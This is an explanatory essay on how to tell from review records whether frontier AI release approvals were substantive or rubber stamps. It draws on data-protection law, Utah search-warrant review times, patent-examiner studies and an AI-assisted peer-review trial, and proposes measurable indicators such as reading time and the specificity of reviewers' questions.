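# Observable Signs That an AI Release Approval Was Substantive or a Rubber Stamp

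## What a release approval is and when it is a rubber stamp

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating attacks on computer networks. Staff write up the results, and an authorized person or body decides whether the company may deploy the model. A release approval is a recorded decision that it may, with or without conditions. By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies relevant to these decisions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that all twelve have some provision for accountability and nine name conditions under which the developer would halt a deployment.

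A director or regulator who looks back at an approval has to judge from the review record whether the reviewers examined the material or only signed. The review record is everything the review leaves behind: the submission and its versions, access logs, comments, minutes, decisions and dates.

### From submission to launch

A review starts when the team responsible for a model submits a file. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a capability threshold, they add a Safeguards Report, which describes how the deployment could lead to severe harm, which safeguards address each path to that harm, how well they work, what risk remains and where the information is weak. Much of the file can be old, because OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond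 those already in place. A reviewer may therefore receive a short new section added to a report that the same people accepted months earlier. If the record doesn't mark which pages are new, every later measurement of the review is harder.

Someone is then supposed to read the file, but may not. Reading leaves less evidence than any other step, because a log can show that a person opened a document but very little about what they learned from it.

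Reviewers leave more evidence of their work when they ask questions. OpenAI's reviewers can call for a "deep dive", which may mean expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or laboratory studies by outsiders. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff collect internal feedback aimed at weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the people who approve the report receive that feedback with it. Some comments may come from an AI model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, the company's own model. A record has to label such comments, or readers will mistake them for evidence that a human read the text.

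After the questions, the submitter revises the file, the safeguards or the model. The decision-maker then approves, approves with conditions (requirements the developer must meet before or after release for the approval to hold), defers or rejects, unless the submitter withdraws first. Real processes offer fewer options. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other deployment conditions or better safeguards. That list doesn't include a flat rejection. OpenAI did cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behavior in internal tests, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But the group could regularly send work back without ever formally rejecting a release, and someone who counted only formal rejections could miss this.

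Launch is the last stage, and the model has often been used before then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own controls, and Anthropic's report describes a review before internal deployment. One model can therefore receive several approvals, so an analyst has to decide which one they are studying.

| Step | What a full record would hold |
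| --- | --- |
| Submission | Authors, date, version, length, tests run, stated limitations, parts reused from earlier reports |
| Reading | Who received the file, who opened which part, when and for how long |
| Questions | The text of each question, who asked it, the passage or test it concerns, the answer |
| Revision | Differences between versions, the reason for each change, new test results |
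| Decision | Outcome, conditions, names, reasons, dissent, date and hour |
| Launch | Date announced, date shipped, version shipped, proof that the developer met the conditions |

This is an ideal. OpenAI commits to documenting the relevant reports sent to its advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. That covers the first row and most of the fifth, but not rows two to four, which would contain most of the evidence about attention.

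### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the reports and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's decisions. Leadership can also act without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above both and has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The framework also allows the board to reverse a decision. This basic order predates the current framework, since OpenAI (2024) already described a group that recommends, leaders who decide and a board that oversees. The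 order may change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who carries out the company's scaling policy, has the power to approve deployment decisions. The main safety document, the Risk Report, appears every three to six months rather than with each model, but a public release significantly more capable than any the company has already analysed needs a separate analysis. The chief executive and the officer approve the Risk Report and judge whether the assessment is adequate. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve in advance only when the case for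 going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, roughly the argument that other companies' models already pose the danger.

Microsoft rates a model's tracked capabilities as low, medium, high or critical risk and uses that rating to inform its decisions on safeguards and deployment, according to the policy text that METR reproduces.

At the two developers with the most detailed published procedures, the chief executive takes part in the final approval and is also responsible for the product awaiting release. Their approvals can still be substantive, but the existence of a committee is weak evidence that they are.

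### Would a worse submission have fared worse?

A review is substantive if the reviewers would have treated a worse submission differently. A rubber stamp is an approval they would have given whatever the submission said. These definitions concern the decision, not the effort behind it. A committee can spend three weeks on a file and write forty pages of comments, but if the chief executive had already decided to launch and would have gone ahead regardless, the approval was a rubber stamp, even though the review was honest. A reviewer who only checks one number against a threshold has still substantively reviewed that number.

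This second case is close to real practice. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and if a model stays below them, the advisory group may conclude that no further action is needed. A model that scored higher would be treated differently, so the outcome does depend on content. But if the evaluators tested the model badly and its score was too low, only a reviewer who examined the method would notice. OpenAI does ask for a judgement that considers how robust the methods are. "Substantive" is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who calls an approval substantive has to specify which kind of defect they mean.

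A single approval can't show whether the review was substantive. Careful and careless reviewers would both approve a sound model, and their approvals would look the same on paper. Their decisions differ only when a submission is bad, and they may never have received one. Good reviewers also receive fewer bad submissions, because submitters hold back or fix what they expect a strict reviewer to reject (a selection effect).

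Checking that every step took place also doesn't help much. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and the policy states that this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such an audit can catch a missing signature, but it would pass a rubber-stamp approval that had all its signatures.

The cleanest way to learn whether reviewers would have decided differently on a different submission is a seeded test, in which someone submits a file with a known, deliberately placed defect and sees whether the reviewers find it. Without such a test, a review with several rounds offers some evidence. If the reviewers deferred the first version and approved the second, they treated two submissions differently, though the first may have been made weak on purpose so that they would defer it. The written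 reasons can also help. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. A reviewer who names those conditions precisely, rather than in terms vague enough to fit any model, has partly stated what would have changed the decision.

### Three ways to fail

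Approvals that don't depend on content can come about in three quite different ways, and the remedies have little in common.

The reviewers may not have read the material because they lacked time, trusted the submitter, or assumed a colleague had read it. Access logs and timestamps can help establish whether they read it, and giving reviewers more time or fewer pages might fix the problem.

Approvers may have read all the material without being competent to judge it. A lawyer can read every line of an evaluation of virology skills and miss that the test was too easy. The time logs will look excellent, and the only sign of the problem, if there is one, will be that the lawyer asks about wording and never about the method. The developers' policies reflect some awareness of this problem. OpenAI's advisory group may obtain independent expert opinions on the evidence, and Anthropic wants its external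 reviewers to know how evaluations of dangerous capabilities can mislead.

An approval can also be a rubber stamp because the reviewers understood the problem but had no power to refuse. Their questions may be excellent, but afterwards objections go unanswered, nobody enforces the conditions, or leadership sets the recommendations aside. A reviewer whose next appointment depends on the person waiting for the launch has less power than their formal role gives them. Anthropic's rule that external reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation addresses that kind of pressure.

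Most single indicators are sensitive to one of these failures and blind to the others. Reading time, for instance, carries no information about power.

### How data-protection law defines token review

European data-protection regulators have written a test for rubber-stamped approvals of automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank might try to avoid the article by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal its scoring software produces. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data-protection authorities, ruled this out in its guidelines on automated decision-making and profiling, revised in 2018. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence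 to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output with no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

Authority, competence and attention to the data are the opposites of the three failures, and "actual influence on the result" is close to dependence on content. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office adopted these factors in its guidance on AI and data protection. It also expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret the recommendation and to consider additional factors. It warns that if a reviewer routinely agrees with the system and can't demonstrate a genuine assessment, the decisions may legally count as solely automated. The burden of proof is therefore on the reviewer, but routine agreement counts against them only if they can't show that they assessed the cases. The UK's Data (Use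 and Access) Act 2025 put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into statute.

In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, the real decision in a release review may be made before anyone signs the approval, in the advisory group's recommendation or even in the evaluators' summary.

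I think the factors apply well to any approval system, but the settings differ. The GDPR test applies to one person checking a machine's output about another person, often thousands of times, so a pattern of agreement soon becomes visible. A release reviewer assesses a long argument by colleagues about a single product, and the next comparable case may be months away.

### Indicators, base rates and likelihood ratios

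An indicator is a quantity computed from the review record that we expect to differ between substantive reviews and rubber stamps, such as the number of written questions reviewers sent before the decision. Readers need two more ideas to interpret an indicator, which are explained here with invented figures.

A base rate is how common something is before anyone examines the case at hand. If 10 of every 100 submissions deserve refusal, the base rate of bad submissions is 10%.

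A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the review was a rubber stamp than if it was substantive. Suppose 10 of every 100 submissions are bad, and careful reviewers catch 8 of those and never refuse a good one. They approve 92 in 100, while rubber-stampers approve all 100, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.00/0.92, or about 1.09. This would move an observer from 50% to about 52% in favour of a rubber stamp, so the approval alone is weak evidence. In general, if a share *b* of submissions deserves refusal and careful reviewers catch a share *d* of those, one approval has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *bd*). If half of all submissions were bad and careful reviewers still caught 80% of them, the ratio would be about 1.67.

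Suppose that 60% of rubber stamps show no written questions, against 10% of substantive reviews. The likelihood ratio is 6, so an observer who started at even odds would now put the probability of a rubber stamp at about 86%. But if only one approval in twenty is a rubber stamp, the absence of questions raises the probability from 5% to about 24%, and the review was still probably substantive. An observer with several indicators can't simply multiply their ratios, because a reviewer who had only an hour probably also asked nothing, and the second fact adds little evidence to the first.

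Real values for these figures would have to come from measured reviews, and there appears to be no public dataset of AI release reviews. Most of the measured evidence comes from other systems in which someone approves a written request: search warrants, patents, drugs, surveillance orders, software code changes, and research on human subjects. This evidence is most applicable to AI releases where it concerns how people behave when they read long technical files with limited time, and least applicable as a source of benchmark numbers. For example, a patent office's normal approval rate is no guide to a normal rate for an AI developer, because the office rules on a great many applications from outsiders and the developer rules on a small number of its own models.

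## Review time relative to the amount of material

A record of how long reviewers had a file open can sometimes prove that they didn't read all of it. The review rate is the number of words in the material divided by the minutes spent on it, so someone who spends 50 minutes on 10,000 words has a rate of 200 words per minute. A very high rate is strong evidence that the reviewer skipped or skimmed. A low rate is weaker evidence of care, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

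Anyone who has the submission can count *W*. Most of the trouble lies in *t*.

### Which clock to use

The time between submission and decision mostly measures how long a file waited in the queue, though it is easy to calculate because almost every record includes both dates. If a team submits a file on Friday evening and a committee approves it on Tuesday morning, the gap is more than three days, even though the committee may not have opened the file until that morning. By this measure, an overworked committee with a backlog looks more careful than one that reads each file as it arrives.

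In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) rejected this measure of how long judges take to review search warrants because it doesn't show when the judge began reading. They could use a more accurate one because Utah's electronic system also logs when a judge first opens an application. As far as they know, no other state records this.

The time from first opening to decision still includes phone calls, interruptions and filling in the decision, so it is an upper bound on reading time. Dividing the length of the file by that time gives the slowest pace at which the reviewer could have read all of it. If even that pace is implausibly fast, some of the file went unread, but a plausible pace does not establish that the reviewer read it all. The bound fails if the reviewer read any of the file outside the system. A judge who opens a new application on a screen has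 probably never seen it before, but a member of a release committee may have read a draft the week before or printed the file and taken it home.

Some document systems log active time, counting only the minutes in which the user scrolls, types or changes pages. This is a better measure of reading than how long the file is open, but it can be too low if a reviewer studies one graph for ten minutes without touching the mouse, or too high if a reviewer scrolls to the end while talking to a colleague. An AI developer that wants usable evidence would do best to log both the time open and the active time for each section of the file.

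### Search warrants in Utah

Police in the United States usually need a judge's approval to search a home. An officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained the records of 33,465 applications that officers filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. About 120 judges reviewed them. The system logged, to the second, when the officer submitted the affidavit, when the judge first viewed it, when the judge decided and when the officer served the warrant.

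| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Three-quarters took at most | Mean without 17 outliers | Mean of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 | 6:47 | 14:23 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 | 20:51 | 108:48 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 | 38:04 | 64:29 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 | 9:03 | 22:45 |

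(Times in minutes and seconds, from first opening to decision.)

Judges reviewed half of all warrant applications in 3 minutes and 3 seconds or less, and a tenth of approvals took under 57 seconds, including the clicks needed to issue the warrant. Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, although they could be quicker, since a judge can refuse over one missing element but must check them all to approve. The authors think that judges start out expecting to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Denials may also take longer partly because the judge has to give a reason.

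The median approved affidavit had 979 words. Adults read nonfiction silently at about 238 words per minute, according to a meta-analysis the researchers cite, so an ordinary reader would need a little over four minutes. Judges may well read faster, but when the researchers compared each approval with reading speeds from 350 to 650 words per minute, a substantial share of the reviews were too short for a full reading even at the top speed. They conclude that judges skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved.

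Judges and lawyers who saw early versions of these results offered several innocent explanations, and the authors tested four of them:

- Drunk-driving warrants are formulaic and urgent. Judges did approve them faster, with a median of 1:58, but without them the median for approvals rises only to 3:11.
- Much of an affidavit is standard text or a description of the officer's career. The authors used a language model to isolate the factual part, which had a median length of 465 words, and still found many reviews too short to cover it.
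- Officers often file nearly identical affidavits for several suspects. When the authors removed every affidavit that closely matched another, the median fell slightly, to 2:38.
- A judge who has already denied an application may only need to check the corrected part. Among first submissions alone, the median approval took 2:53.

The second explanation, that judges went straight to the facts, is more plausible than the paper suggests. At an ordinary pace of 238 words per minute, a judge could read the 465 words of facts in a typical affidavit in just under two minutes and have time to spare. But this doesn't account for the fastest reviews, because in 57 seconds the same judge would read only about 226 words, and three-quarters of the affidavits had at least 292 words of facts.

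The paper lists four limitations. The researchers had the text of approved affidavits only, because the state doesn't keep the others for long, so they couldn't compare review rates for approvals and denials. They also had no independent standard for how long a review should take. This limitation matters most for anyone who wants to borrow the method, because a short review of an easy file can be adequate. Their clock overstates reading time, for the reasons above, which strengthens their case because the true reading times were shorter. The underlying records may also contain errors. The researchers read a random sample of 231 approved warrants to see whether fast reviews were associated with mistakes. They expected most to be justified, and found several with thin grounds. In one, a judge let police take DNA from two people because officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat, although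 nothing in the affidavit explained what the DNA was for.

Speed also varied widely between judges. In one district, the slowest took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. With other factors held constant, each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less per warrant, and former criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than other judges. Former defence lawyers may be faster because they know where warrants usually go wrong. Long-serving judges may be faster for the same reason or because they have stopped looking for problems, and review time alone doesn't show which.

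The three-minute figure is not a suitable benchmark for AI releases, because the judges were on call, often at night, and read short forms alone, one after another. The same way of measuring review time still applies, and so do the objections about familiar and standard text.

### A median of three minutes and an average of twelve

The Utah judiciary rejected the findings in April 2026. According to *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (KSL NewsRadio, 2026), the judiciary said that it had raised problems with the methods and inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that the authors chose not to make the corrections it suggested. The judiciary put the average review at about 12 minutes, based on its own data.

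The judiciary's average lies between the study's two averages, which are 9:03 without the outliers and 22:45 with them. It seems to contradict the study's three-minute figure, but that figure is a median. The radio station made the contradiction seem greater by calling both figures averages.

The gap comes from a handful of extremely long reviews. The longest lasted 181,774 minutes, or about 126 days, presumably because a judge opened an application and forgot it. That review alone adds nearly five and a half minutes to the average across all 33,465. The researchers dropped the seventeen reviews that ran over 60 hours, and their figures imply that those seventeen account for about 60% of all the recorded time. Even without them, more than three-quarters of reviews are shorter than the average. So judges could spend an average of 12 minutes per warrant even if the typical warrant gets three.

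The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess, because the statement as broadcast didn't include details of the inaccuracies. The authors discuss one possible cause. Some judges reported that the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and if logging back in restarted the clock, the recorded times would be too short. The authors looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that restarted clocks would probably leave no trace in the version of the data they received. A median computed from the judiciary's own records would do much more to settle the dispute than an average would.

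An AI developer that reports an "average review time" of several hours per release could be making the same mistake, or exploiting it. A developer with only five or ten reviews can list the time spent on each instead of reporting an average.

### Patent examiners who get less time

The Utah data can't show whether the judges would have refused more warrants if they had read longer. Slow judges might differ from fast ones in temperament or receive harder cases. Measuring the effect of review time itself requires varying it while keeping the reviewer the same.

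The US Patent Office sets an expected number of hours for each application, based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allowance by 10 to 15%. An examiner of artificial-intelligence patents gets 45.1 hours per application at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study what happens when reviewers have to work faster. They matched 1.4 million applications that reached a final decision between 2002 and 2012 to about 9,000 examiners, and compared each examiner's record with their own at earlier grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive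 better inventions to review than they did before.

Individual examiners granted patents at a higher rate after each promotion. The grant rate was 19 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, and the overall rate was 68%. The difference fell to about 11 points after controlling for years of experience, and it was about 9 points among examiners who passed through every grade from 7 to 14.

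The share of rejections based on obviousness also fell by 4.4 percentage points between grades 7 and 14. Obviousness is the most laborious ground for rejection, because the examiner has to find several earlier inventions and explain how an ordinary engineer would have combined them. Frakes and Wasserman roughly measured search effort by the share of earlier inventions cited in a patent that came from the examiner and not from the applicant, which fell by 4 points. This measure deserves less weight because it covers only granted patents, and promotion changes which patents examiners grant.

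Within each grade, the grant rate eventually fell, which is the opposite of what would happen if examiners became more lenient with experience. After the jump at grade 14, the rate was about 2 points lower by an examiner's fifth or sixth year there, and about 7 points lower from the ninth year on. Another possible explanation is that senior examiners have fewer people checking their work, since the last two promotions bring the right to sign decisions alone and supervisors may relax informally before that. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where formal authority didn't change, and that obviousness rejections fell more consistently than quicker kinds. An examiner who merely wanted less work would have less reason to drop the slow rejections in particular. A time effect is therefore the better explanation, though the evidence doesn't exclude some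 shirking.

A later study of drug patents by the same researchers, Frakes and Wasserman's *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), removes much of the remaining doubt. It examined patents on secondary features of a drug, such as how patients take it, and compared them with the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions. Shortly after a promotion, the share of an examiner's granted secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. When a February 2010 reform gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application, the study's markers of patent validity rose sharply. Lighter supervision can't explain that rise, because the reform had nothing to do with promotion. The study found no promotion effect for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check.

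These studies come much closer to showing cause and effect than the warrant data. They support the claim that reviewers of technical documents approve more and search less when they have too little time, which matters for release reviews, though the size of the effect won't carry over. Patent law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of hours without finding a reason to reject must grant it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, someone has to approve a release affirmatively, which on paper reverses the burden. In practice, a reviewer who has found nothing wrong by the evening before a launch may feel a similar pressure to approve.

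The Patent Office also sets the hours allowed for review without regard to the length of the application. A developer could do better by budgeting review hours in proportion to the size of the file and recording both the budget and the time used. In a summary of their findings, Frakes and Wasserman suggest that the office phase in each cut to examiners' hours over a year, since examiners seem to adapt eventually. Release committees might need a similar adjustment period when a developer starts to ship models more often.

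### A worked example

Suppose a developer submits a 75,000-word file on a new model. Reading it once at 238 words per minute takes 5 hours and 15 minutes. According to the log, a reviewer opened the file at 2:00 and approved it at 2:40. At that pace, the reviewer could have read at most 9,520 words, or 13% of the file. Even at 650 words per minute, the warrant study's most generous assumption, the reviewer would have covered only about 35%. In general, the share covered is at most *s* × *t*/*W*, where *s* is the reading speed in words per minute, *t* is the review time in minutes, and *W* is the number of words in the file.

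An ordinary reading pace is probably too fast for this kind of material. An evaluation report contains graphs, tables and statistical claims that a careful reader stops to check, and it may come with the code that ran the tests. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that a recommended limit of 200 lines of code per hour was effective, and that reviewers who kept to it caught more than half of the defects. At that speed, 4,000 lines of evaluation code would take 20 hours to review. Few executives have that much time, so if the record doesn't show that a specialist spent it, the committee took the code on trust.

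Review time alone can sometimes show that a review was not substantive. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Most people can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. Cigna defended the system as a way to pay routine claims faster. Whatever the system's merits, nobody read those patients' files. The case also shows that refusals can be as mechanical as approvals.

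The 40-minute approval is less clear-cut, because four ordinary facts about committee work could change the result.

The reviewer may already know most of the text. If 60,000 of the 75,000 words come unchanged from a report the reviewer read two months ago, only 15,000 are new, and 40 minutes would cover 63% of them. Review time should therefore be measured against the number of new words, which requires comparing the two versions. The warrant study did this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Anyone who copies the method should check the formula, because the worked example in the appendix by de Figueiredo and colleagues doesn't match this definition. Their two ten-word sentences share nine words, which should give 9/11, or about 0.82, but they report 0.9. Similarity scores also don't measure the importance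 of a change. A new report could differ from the old one only by a single test result, which could be the reason to refuse approval.

Reviewers may have read only a summary. A 1,500-word summary takes about six minutes to read, so 40 minutes is enough for several careful readings. Whether reading only the summary is good enough depends on who wrote it. The drug-patent study offers some support for relying on other people's work, since less time did more damage where American examiners could not have seen a European search report on the same invention. But an independent office wrote that report. If the team that wants to launch wrote the summary, the reviewers judged only what that team chose to tell them, and the record should give the summary's length as *W* and list the full file as unread.

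The members may have divided the file among themselves. Eight people with 40 minutes each could just about cover 75,000 words if no two of them read the same page. If all eight read only the opening chapter, the committee covered just 13% of the file. Total hours are the same in both cases, so the log has to show who opened which section. Even if the members divided the file perfectly, the person who read about the model's abilities in virology may never see the chapter on the safeguards meant to contain them.

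Some of the review may have happened in a meeting, which the document log doesn't record. If the evaluators spent two hours presenting results and answering questions, an analyst can add that time using the minutes and the attendance list. It should count only towards the material the evaluators presented, and not towards an appendix that never came up.

After these corrections, having the material open for only 40 minutes is often compatible with a decent review. To explain the short time, the reviewer still has to say which parts were familiar, who read the rest, or where the discussion took place, and the record can confirm or contradict each answer.

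### How review time changes with length

Comparing the durations of several reviews partly avoids the problem of not knowing how long any one review should have taken. If people read what they approve, longer files should take them longer, whatever their reading speed. The relationship is roughly *t* = *a* + *bW*, where *t* is the review time, *W* is the number of words in the file, *a* is the time every review needs for tasks such as logging in, signing and filling in forms, and *b*, the slope, is the extra time per additional word. Reading at 238 words per minute corresponds to a slope of about a quarter of a second per word. A slope of zero means that the length of the file made no difference to the review time.

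One hypothetical committee keeps a 30,000-word file open for 2 hours 40 minutes and a 75,000-word file open for 5 hours 50 minutes. Another keeps files of the same lengths open for 3 hours 50 minutes and 4 hours. The second committee looks more diligent on the shorter file, but it spends only ten more minutes on the longer one, a pace of 4,500 words per minute for the additional 45,000 words. The first spends 190 more minutes, which is almost exactly the ordinary reading pace for those words. The second committee's members probably have half a day set aside and stop when it ends.

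Idle time affects the slope less than it affects any single duration. If reviewers take a half-hour break during every review, *a* rises by half an hour and *b* stays the same. Irregular breaks do more harm because they scatter the measurements and can hide a real relationship. This may have happened in the Utah data.

De Figueiredo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.069 between the length of an approved affidavit and the time a judge spent on it. Length accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in time. For the factual part alone, the correlation was 0.066. In *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, De Figueiredo told UConn Today that so weak a link suggests judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

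The rest of the study supports the milder conclusion that judges, on average, gave longer affidavits more time, though much less than full reading would need. With controls for the judge, place, time and type of warrant, each additional word added about a tenth of a second to the review, a statistically significant effect. That is equivalent to 600 additional words per minute, about the speed at which people scan a text for particular words.

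An ordinary correlation is also very sensitive to extreme values, and even after the authors removed the worst outliers, some approvals had lasted up to 43 hours. Medians are more robust. The study gives them for approved warrants that involved only one type of crime, and the last column here divides one median by the other:

| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median review time | Words per minute |
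| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Drug | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Review time rises with length almost all the way down the table, by about one minute for every 410 words between the shortest type and the longest, although the authors emphasize that the times for the longer types lie within a minute of each other. Six groups are too few to prove much, the drug row contains only 31 warrants, and the types differ in difficulty. Still, it looks as though many judges moved quickly through the whole text, while a minority of forgotten or interrupted reviews obscured the pattern.

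An AI developer has only a handful of releases, whereas Utah had tens of thousands of warrants, and a slope fitted to four or five releases can change sign because one review ran over a long weekend. Measuring review time by section would help. If six reviewers each open twelve sections of a file, a single release yields 72 pairs of section length and review time. The pairs aren't independent, since one hurried reviewer affects twelve of them, but they could show whether the committee spent more time on the long sections or gave every section the same two minutes.

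The slope can also mislead. Longer files tend to describe more dangerous models, and people may spend more time on those because of the danger, even if nobody reads the extra pages. A committee may also do all its reading in advance on paper and then hold a one-hour meeting for every release. The logged times would then show no slope, however carefully its members had read.

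## The number and specificity of reviewers' questions

Written questions show more than a reading log does about how a reviewer understood a file. Someone who asks why the evaluators ran a certain test only once has probably read the page that describes the test, or talked to someone who did. Unlike reading time, questions can also be evidence of competence. However, somebody has to read and judge each question before the questions can be counted.

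### Turning comments into data

The analyst first splits the comments into single questions or requests, because reviewers often pack three into one paragraph, and drops remarks that ask for nothing. Five quantities describe what remains:

- Questions per 10,000 words of new material. Eighteen questions about a 75,000-word file come to 2.4 per 10,000 words, but if only 15,000 of the words are new, the figure is 12.
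- The share of questions that point to a particular passage, figure or test.
- The share that the reviewer could have written without opening the file. A simple check is to swap in the name of a different model and see whether the question still makes sense.
- The share that ask for new evidence, such as another test run, rather than for reassurance or better wording.
- The spread, or the share of the file's sections that drew at least one question. If a file has twelve sections and all eighteen questions concern the summary, the spread is one in twelve.

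A generic question, one that fits any model, can still be useful. For example, a reviewer could reasonably ask "Which tests did you run and leave out of the report?" every time. The codes describe how much a question reveals about how closely the reviewer read the file, not how useful the question is.

Suppose section 4.2 of a submission reports that a model correctly answered 62 of 200 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. That is 31%, and the developer requires stronger safeguards at 35%. A note under the result adds that the model refused to answer 44 of the questions, and that the evaluators scored each refusal as a wrong answer. Two reviewers comment on this (invented) result:

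| Code | "Are we confident that the virology results are robust?" | "Section 4.2 scores 44 refusals as wrong. How does a version trained not to refuse do on those?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points to a passage, figure or test | No, only to a topic | Yes, the note under the result |
| Possible without opening the file | Yes | No |
| Asks for new evidence | No | Yes, a new test run |
| Counts towards the spread | No | Yes, for section 4.2 |

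Eight correct answers among the 44 would bring the score to 35%, so the specific question could change the decision. The evaluators can answer the vague question with "yes".

Some coders would say that "the virology results" does point to a test. The instructions have to settle such cases in advance, and two people should then code the same questions separately, without knowing who asked them or whether the committee approved the release. The share of questions on which they agree overstates their reliability, since two people who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

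κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose one coder calls 30 of 100 questions generic, the other calls 25 generic, and they agree on 85. By chance they would agree on 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 60%, so κ is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63, which means they got a bit more than 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Eighteen questions from a single release are too few for a stable κ, so coders would have to pool several releases or practise on other reviews first.

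### Vague comments at an AI conference

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial on peer review at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The researchers built a system of several language models that read a paper and a review of it, then privately sent the reviewer suggestions. The system looked for vague or unjustified criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. A comment counted as vague if it didn't give the authors enough to act on. For example, one reviewer asked for more detail about the experimental setup but didn't say which details were missing.

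The researchers assigned 22,467 reviews to the feedback group and 22,364 to a control group. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89 times. That result overstates the system's benefit a little, because the sample contained only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, and people tend to rate longer reviews higher.

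Prompting reviewers to be specific had small effects on the later stages of review. Authors wrote an average of 855 words in reply to reviewers in the feedback group and 807 words to the others, and reviewers in the feedback group also wrote slightly longer replies. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial didn't measure whether the conference chose better papers, which could have happened even with similar acceptance rates.

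The system found nothing to improve in only 2,692 of the reviews assigned to feedback, about 12%. Either almost every expert reviewer writes something vague, or the system had a low threshold for flagging comments. The second seems at least partly true, because the system also flagged a question that named two assumptions and the two theorems that depended on them. Its feedback described the question as excellent but still requested more. A few vague comments in a release review are therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

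Another reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The question looks specific, but the paper already had a table of results for one Llama model. A coding scheme should have a separate code for questions that the file already answers, since they are the most direct sign in the comments that someone skipped a section or that the authors made the answer hard to find. After the system pointed to the table, the reviewer asked about a newer Llama model and a particular dataset.

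The revised question looks more expert than the original, though the same person wrote both within days of each other. In another of the paper's examples, the reviewer copied two of the system's suggested questions word for word. Specific wording is good evidence of reading only if a human reviewer came up with it, so the record has to keep first drafts.

### Code that nobody discussed

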